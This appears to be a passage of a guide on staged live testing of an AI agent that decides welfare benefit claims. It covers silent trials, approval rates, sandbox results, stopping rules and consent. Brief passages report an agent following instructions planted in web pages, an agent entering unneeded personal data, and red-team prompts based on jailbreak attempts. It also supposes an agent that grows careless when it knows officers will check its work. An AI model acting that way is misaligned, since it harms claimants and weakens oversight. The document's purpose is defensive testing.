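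There is also no standard way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in their methods and measures. A claim that a system passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of how the trial was run and what it measured.

A silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can measure accuracy, speed and technical reliability, but cannot directly show that AI reduces pathologists' workload. Gallifant and colleagues did not measure whether patients got treatment sooner or avoided hospital. Few developers seem to go on to test whether patients benefit. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three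 of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Why success under approval is not enough

When officers approve every decision, the department sees the combined performance of the agent and the officers. If the agent proposes a wrong decision at rate *a*, and officers catch a share *c* of the wrong proposals, then:

failure rate with approval = *a*(1 − *c*)

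Suppose the agent gets 0.5 per cent of 2,000 proposals wrong and officers catch 80 per cent of its errors. Ten proposals are wrong, but only two wrong decisions reach claimants. If the department then removed the approval step and gave the agent all 20,000 monthly claims, 100 wrong decisions would reach claimants each month, instead of the 20 it might expect from the earlier rate.

To measure *c*, the department can plant wrong proposals, as in the pilot, but the software must hold any that an officer approves. Otherwise the test could stop somebody's payment.

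The agent's own error rate may also rise when approval ends. An officer who corrects a wrong account number at the start of a claim prevents the later mistakes it would have caused. And if the agent is told in its instructions that an officer will check its work, it may propose doubtful payments that it would otherwise refer to someone.

Gallifant and colleagues also found signs that reviewers may rely too much on a system's suggestions. They had 17 research staff label 20 notes, some with the system's suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. Agreement on the severity of current side effects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on another. But the share of correct severity labels rose only from 80.0 to 84.3 per cent, a difference that could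 be due to chance. Accuracy on some other labels did improve. The researchers think staff probably anchored on the suggestions, and they could not tell useful consistency from complacency. In the benefits office, too, officers could agree with one another because they had all approved the same wrong decision.

Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes how Dayos, a software company, applies this to an agent that handles IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit its work every two weeks. For moderately serious requests, it proposes a solution and waits for approval. It cannot change anyone's permissions at all.

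### The UK's sandbox and live tests for financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has separate schemes for early and late tests. The FCA says its Supercharged Sandbox, which offers synthetic data, is for firms still exploring and experimenting. AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature prototype that they expect to launch soon. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), these firms test in controlled market environments under the regulator's oversight, with help from a technical partner, Advai.

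The first group of firms joined the FCA's live AI testing in October 2025. *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that the second group has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their systems support people's investment decisions, explain credit scores, detect money laundering and check customers' identities. Tests began in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, and an evaluation report will follow in the first quarter of 2027 (Markets Media, 2026).

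It is therefore too early to know whether success in the sandbox predicts success with real customers. The most useful result would be a comparison of sandbox and live performance for each firm that uses both schemes. Firms that test later could then estimate how much to discount a good result on synthetic data.

### Google and Singapore's agent sandbox

Singapore's trial with Google, which used an agent for three purposes, has already produced results. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that the trial began in August 2025 and lasted about four months.

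In the first, the agent checked government websites and found the inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses that testers had planted. It also measured how quickly pages and searches responded. CSA does not say whether the testers planted the faults in live sites or in copies.

In the second, the agent tested the safety of real chatbots. IMDA says the testers based their prompts on real attempts to get around chatbots' safeguards. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent entered the prompts almost perfectly. But it worked from screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately, which matters if somebody judges the chatbot by those copies. Early on, the model's own safety filters also blocked some test prompts.

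In the third, the agent helped people apply for social assistance by guiding them through the whole form and asking about missing financial details. It entered personal details the application did not need, and it occasionally went to other, potentially malicious websites because it mistook text on a page for instructions. CSA and IMDA do not make clear whether the applicants' details were real or invented.

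These results are good evidence that such an agent can do the tasks and that it has some specific weaknesses. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail, because the published summaries give the frequency of most failures only as "occasionally" or "in a significant number of cases". CSA and IMDA also do not report what happened to any application after the agent filled it in, or how the agent performed over months without close supervision. The participants discussed having several agents check one another's work, but CSA describes this as exploratory.

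### Checks to repeat on the live system

A pilot in a copy of the claims system tests the copy's settings. Before the agent acts alone on a real claim, the department should repeat some checks on the live system, using fictional claimants whose post and payments go to the department itself:

- Testers log in with the agent's live account and try to open files and order payments that should be off limits. In a case IMDA describes, the consultancy Knovel tested a property company's agent with seven user accounts and four kinds of business data. It compared the answers that restricted and authorised users received, since an agent can reveal a figure without opening the file to anyone.
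- An officer stops the agent in the middle of a busy day, from every device that officers would use. Testers count the letters and payments that still go out.
- Testers order several £1 payments and cancel them after different delays, to find out when a payment becomes permanent.
- Someone who did not watch the agent reconstructs one of its decisions from the log. Testers also confirm that neither the agent nor its operators can delete entries.
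- Testers trigger the alerts, for example with a forbidden lookup or the same tool call fifty times in a row, and measure how long it takes someone to respond at three in the morning. IMDA suggests that a serious alert should pause the agent until a person has looked at it.
- The agent works through fictional claims at the rate of the busiest hour of the month. Testers watch for slow responses, lost confirmations and duplicate payments.

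Staff who answer claimants also need testing. A tester could call posing as a claimant whose payment has stopped and see whether the person who answers can find the AI agent's decision and change it.

### How much harm to risk, and when to stop

The department should decide before each step how many serious failures it could accept and put right, and choose the size of the step accordingly. Suppose the agent has acted alone on *n* claims without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be about 3/*n*. If the department can accept *h* serious failures in the next step, then:

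largest next step ≈ *h* / (3/*n*) = *hn*/3

If the department can accept three serious failures in a step (*h* = 3), the next step can be as large as all the earlier ones combined. After 200 clean claims, it can try another 200, then 400, then 800. If it can accept only one serious failure, each step can be only a third as large as the total so far. *h* limits the average number of failures, so an unlucky step could still have more. The calculation also assumes the new claims are of the same kinds as the old ones.

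The department has no live record to rely on at the first step, so it has to limit the damage in other ways, such as capping payments. If the agent can pay at most £400 on each of 200 claims, the errors would cost no more than £80,000 even if every payment were wrong.

The department should also write its stopping rules in advance, while nobody is under pressure to excuse a failure. A single payment to a stranger, leaked file or ignored order to stop should halt the agent at once. For less serious errors, the department can set a total that triggers a stop. If it tolerates a misaddressed reminder in one claim in 100, it should expect about four in a step of 400 claims. If it stops the agent at nine, an agent with exactly the tolerated error rate has about a 2 per cent chance of being stopped. Officers can check the total every day without a statistical correction, because it can only go up.

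A stopping rule can take effect only once the department discovers a failure. If the agent decides 5,000 claims a month and the department typically takes ten days to discover an error, the agent will decide about 1,700 more claims in the meantime. The department should therefore have officers check a random sample each day instead of waiting for complaints.

Repeated checks need a statistical correction when the department wants proof of safety. Suppose it will widen the agent's role once the results show, with 95 per cent confidence, that errors affect fewer than 1 per cent of claims. The agent could pass with no errors in 299 claims, one in 473, two in 628, three in 773 or four in 913. An agent that fails on exactly 1 per cent of claims has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each check on its own. But if the department checks at all five points and accepts the first pass, the chance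 rises to about 12 per cent, because the agent has five opportunities to pass.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent equally among the planned checks. With five checks, each gets 1 per cent, and the first requires 459 clean claims instead of 299. Clinical trials often save most of the allowance for the last check, which makes that check less demanding. Whatever method the department uses to prove safety, it should not wait for statistical proof of danger before stopping, because continuing by mistake may leave claimants unable to pay their rent, which is worse than losing a few weeks.

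### A staged release of the benefits agent

In the example release below, which follows these rules, a "serious failure" means that money or private information goes to the wrong person, or that a claimant wrongly loses a payment.

| Step | Live claims | What the agent may do | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | 20,000 | Decide, with no effect | About 338 errors | Repair the agent |
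| 2. Shadow mode again | 20,000 | The same | About 100 errors | Continue |
| 3. Proposals | 2,000 | Propose decisions to officers | 10 wrong proposals, of which officers approve 2 | Continue |
| 4. Small share | 200 | Award up to £400 alone, but refer every refusal to an officer | One overpayment | Continue |
| 5. Small share again | 200 | The same | No serious failure | Continue |
| 6. Larger share | 400 | The same | One payment to a claimant's former partner | Stop, repair and restart the count |
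| 7. Five new steps | 200, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 | The same | No serious failure | Add a permission |
| 8. Refusals | 200 | Also refuse claims, with a 14-day delay | No serious failure | Continue in larger steps |

The figure for step 1 requires some work. The agent and the officers disagree on 400 of the 20,000 claims. Senior officers review all 400 and find the agent wrong in 240 and the first officer wrong in 160. They also review 600 of the 19,600 claims on which the two agreed, and find three where both were wrong. This suggests another 98 shared errors:

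agent's errors ≈ 240 + 19,600 × 3/600 = 338

officers' errors ≈ 160 + 19,600 × 3/600 = 258

If the department had reviewed only the disagreements, it would have missed the shared errors. The estimate of 98 is very uncertain because it is based on three cases. The true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 285, so a larger sample would be worth the officers' time.

In step 4 the agent can award money but not refuse it, so most of its mistakes will cost the department money rather than leave a claimant without any, provided the department promises not to reclaim overpayments the agent caused. But the failure in step 6 leaves the right claimant unpaid. The department pays her that day, stops the agent and finds that it used an old account number. After repairing the agent, the department starts again with 200 claims, because the earlier clean record was for a different version.

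Step 7 brings the new total to 3,200 claims without a serious failure, which puts the upper bound on the serious failure rate at about 0.09 per cent. At 20,000 claims a month, there could still be about 19 serious failures a month. These claims also provide no evidence about refusals, so step 8 begins with 200 claims again. The department never increases both the number of claims and the agent's permissions in the same step.

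Each step should last at least a month, even if the agent could finish 200 claims in a morning, because claimants may take weeks to notice an error and complain. The agent would then spend 11 months in steps 1 to 7 before it refused its first claim. A department that wanted to move faster could accept more harm in each step or spend more on checks that catch errors before they do damage. A larger masked pilot would not provide the same evidence, because no real payment could go to a claimant's former partner.

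### Which changes call for a new trial

Eleven months is also long enough for a better model to appear. IMDA recommends listing in advance the changes that prompt a review: a new model or tool, a new kind of work, worse performance, or new legal requirements. Small changes to the instructions might need only a light review, while a new model might need a full one.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, however. One sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "avoid unnecessary delays", could make it stop asking for missing evidence. A better approach is to ask which earlier results the change could invalidate:

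| Change | Where to start again |
|---|---|
| New model | The masked tests, then shadow mode |
| New wording in the instructions | The masked tests, then a few days of shadow mode |
| New tool or permission | A small share of claims, for that action only |
| New benefit rules or a new group of claimants | Shadow mode on the affected claims |
| Fewer officers, or a faster pace of review | Planted errors, to measure again how many they catch |

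The department should also keep the previous version ready. If the new version fails, the department can switch back within minutes instead of passing 20,000 claims to officers who may no longer have time for them.

### Is live testing an experiment on claimants?

Live testing is harder to defend in every step where the agent's decisions take effect than in shadow mode, where they don't. Claimants depend on the money, and most cannot apply anywhere else. The ethics boards that approved Gallifant and colleagues' silent (shadow-mode) trial waived consent because the risk was minimal and nobody's care changed, although the system still read patients' private notes.

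The most direct answer for the later steps is to ask claimants for consent. EU rules for real-world tests generally require it, while exempt pilots in US agencies must let people opt out only when possible. Consent means little if claimants who refuse have to wait longer, so the department would have to promise that an officer will decide their claims just as quickly. Consent also affects the evidence, because if only half of the claimants agree, and they are mostly younger people with simple claims, the results do not justify using the agent for everyone else.

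Notifying claimants is a weaker protection. Claimants can learn from a letter that an AI agent made the decision, what evidence it used and how to reach an officer. This helps them challenge a mistake but does not prevent it.

CSA suggests that people can review lower-risk actions afterwards, instead of approving them first, if the outcome is reversible and there is a way to put things right. A wrongly refused benefit only partly meets this condition, because back payment does not undo an eviction. The agent in the example therefore has to wait 14 days before a refusal takes effect, and the department should let claimants use that time to ask for an officer. The department should not rely on claimants to find the agent's errors, because the people least able to appeal may be the ones who most need the money. When it discovers an error, it should check every other claim for the same mistake,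 pay what it owes and cover costs such as late fees.

The best argument for live tests is that a department that skips them ends up experimenting on everybody at launch. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* similarly argues that relying on tests with old data can make AI systems in hospitals riskier. Delay can also do harm. In the example, the repaired agent makes about 100 errors a month in shadow mode, while officers made about 258 in the first month, so claimants might be better off with the agent.

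But that comparison covers only averages. The officers' errors may be spread over all kinds of claimant, while most of the agent's 100 errors may fall on people with unusual disabilities. The department could protect these people by leaving them out of the first live steps, but it would then have no evidence that the agent treats them properly. Officers should keep handling their claims after the general release, until a separate trial in which an officer approves each decision gives good reason to hand them to the agent.
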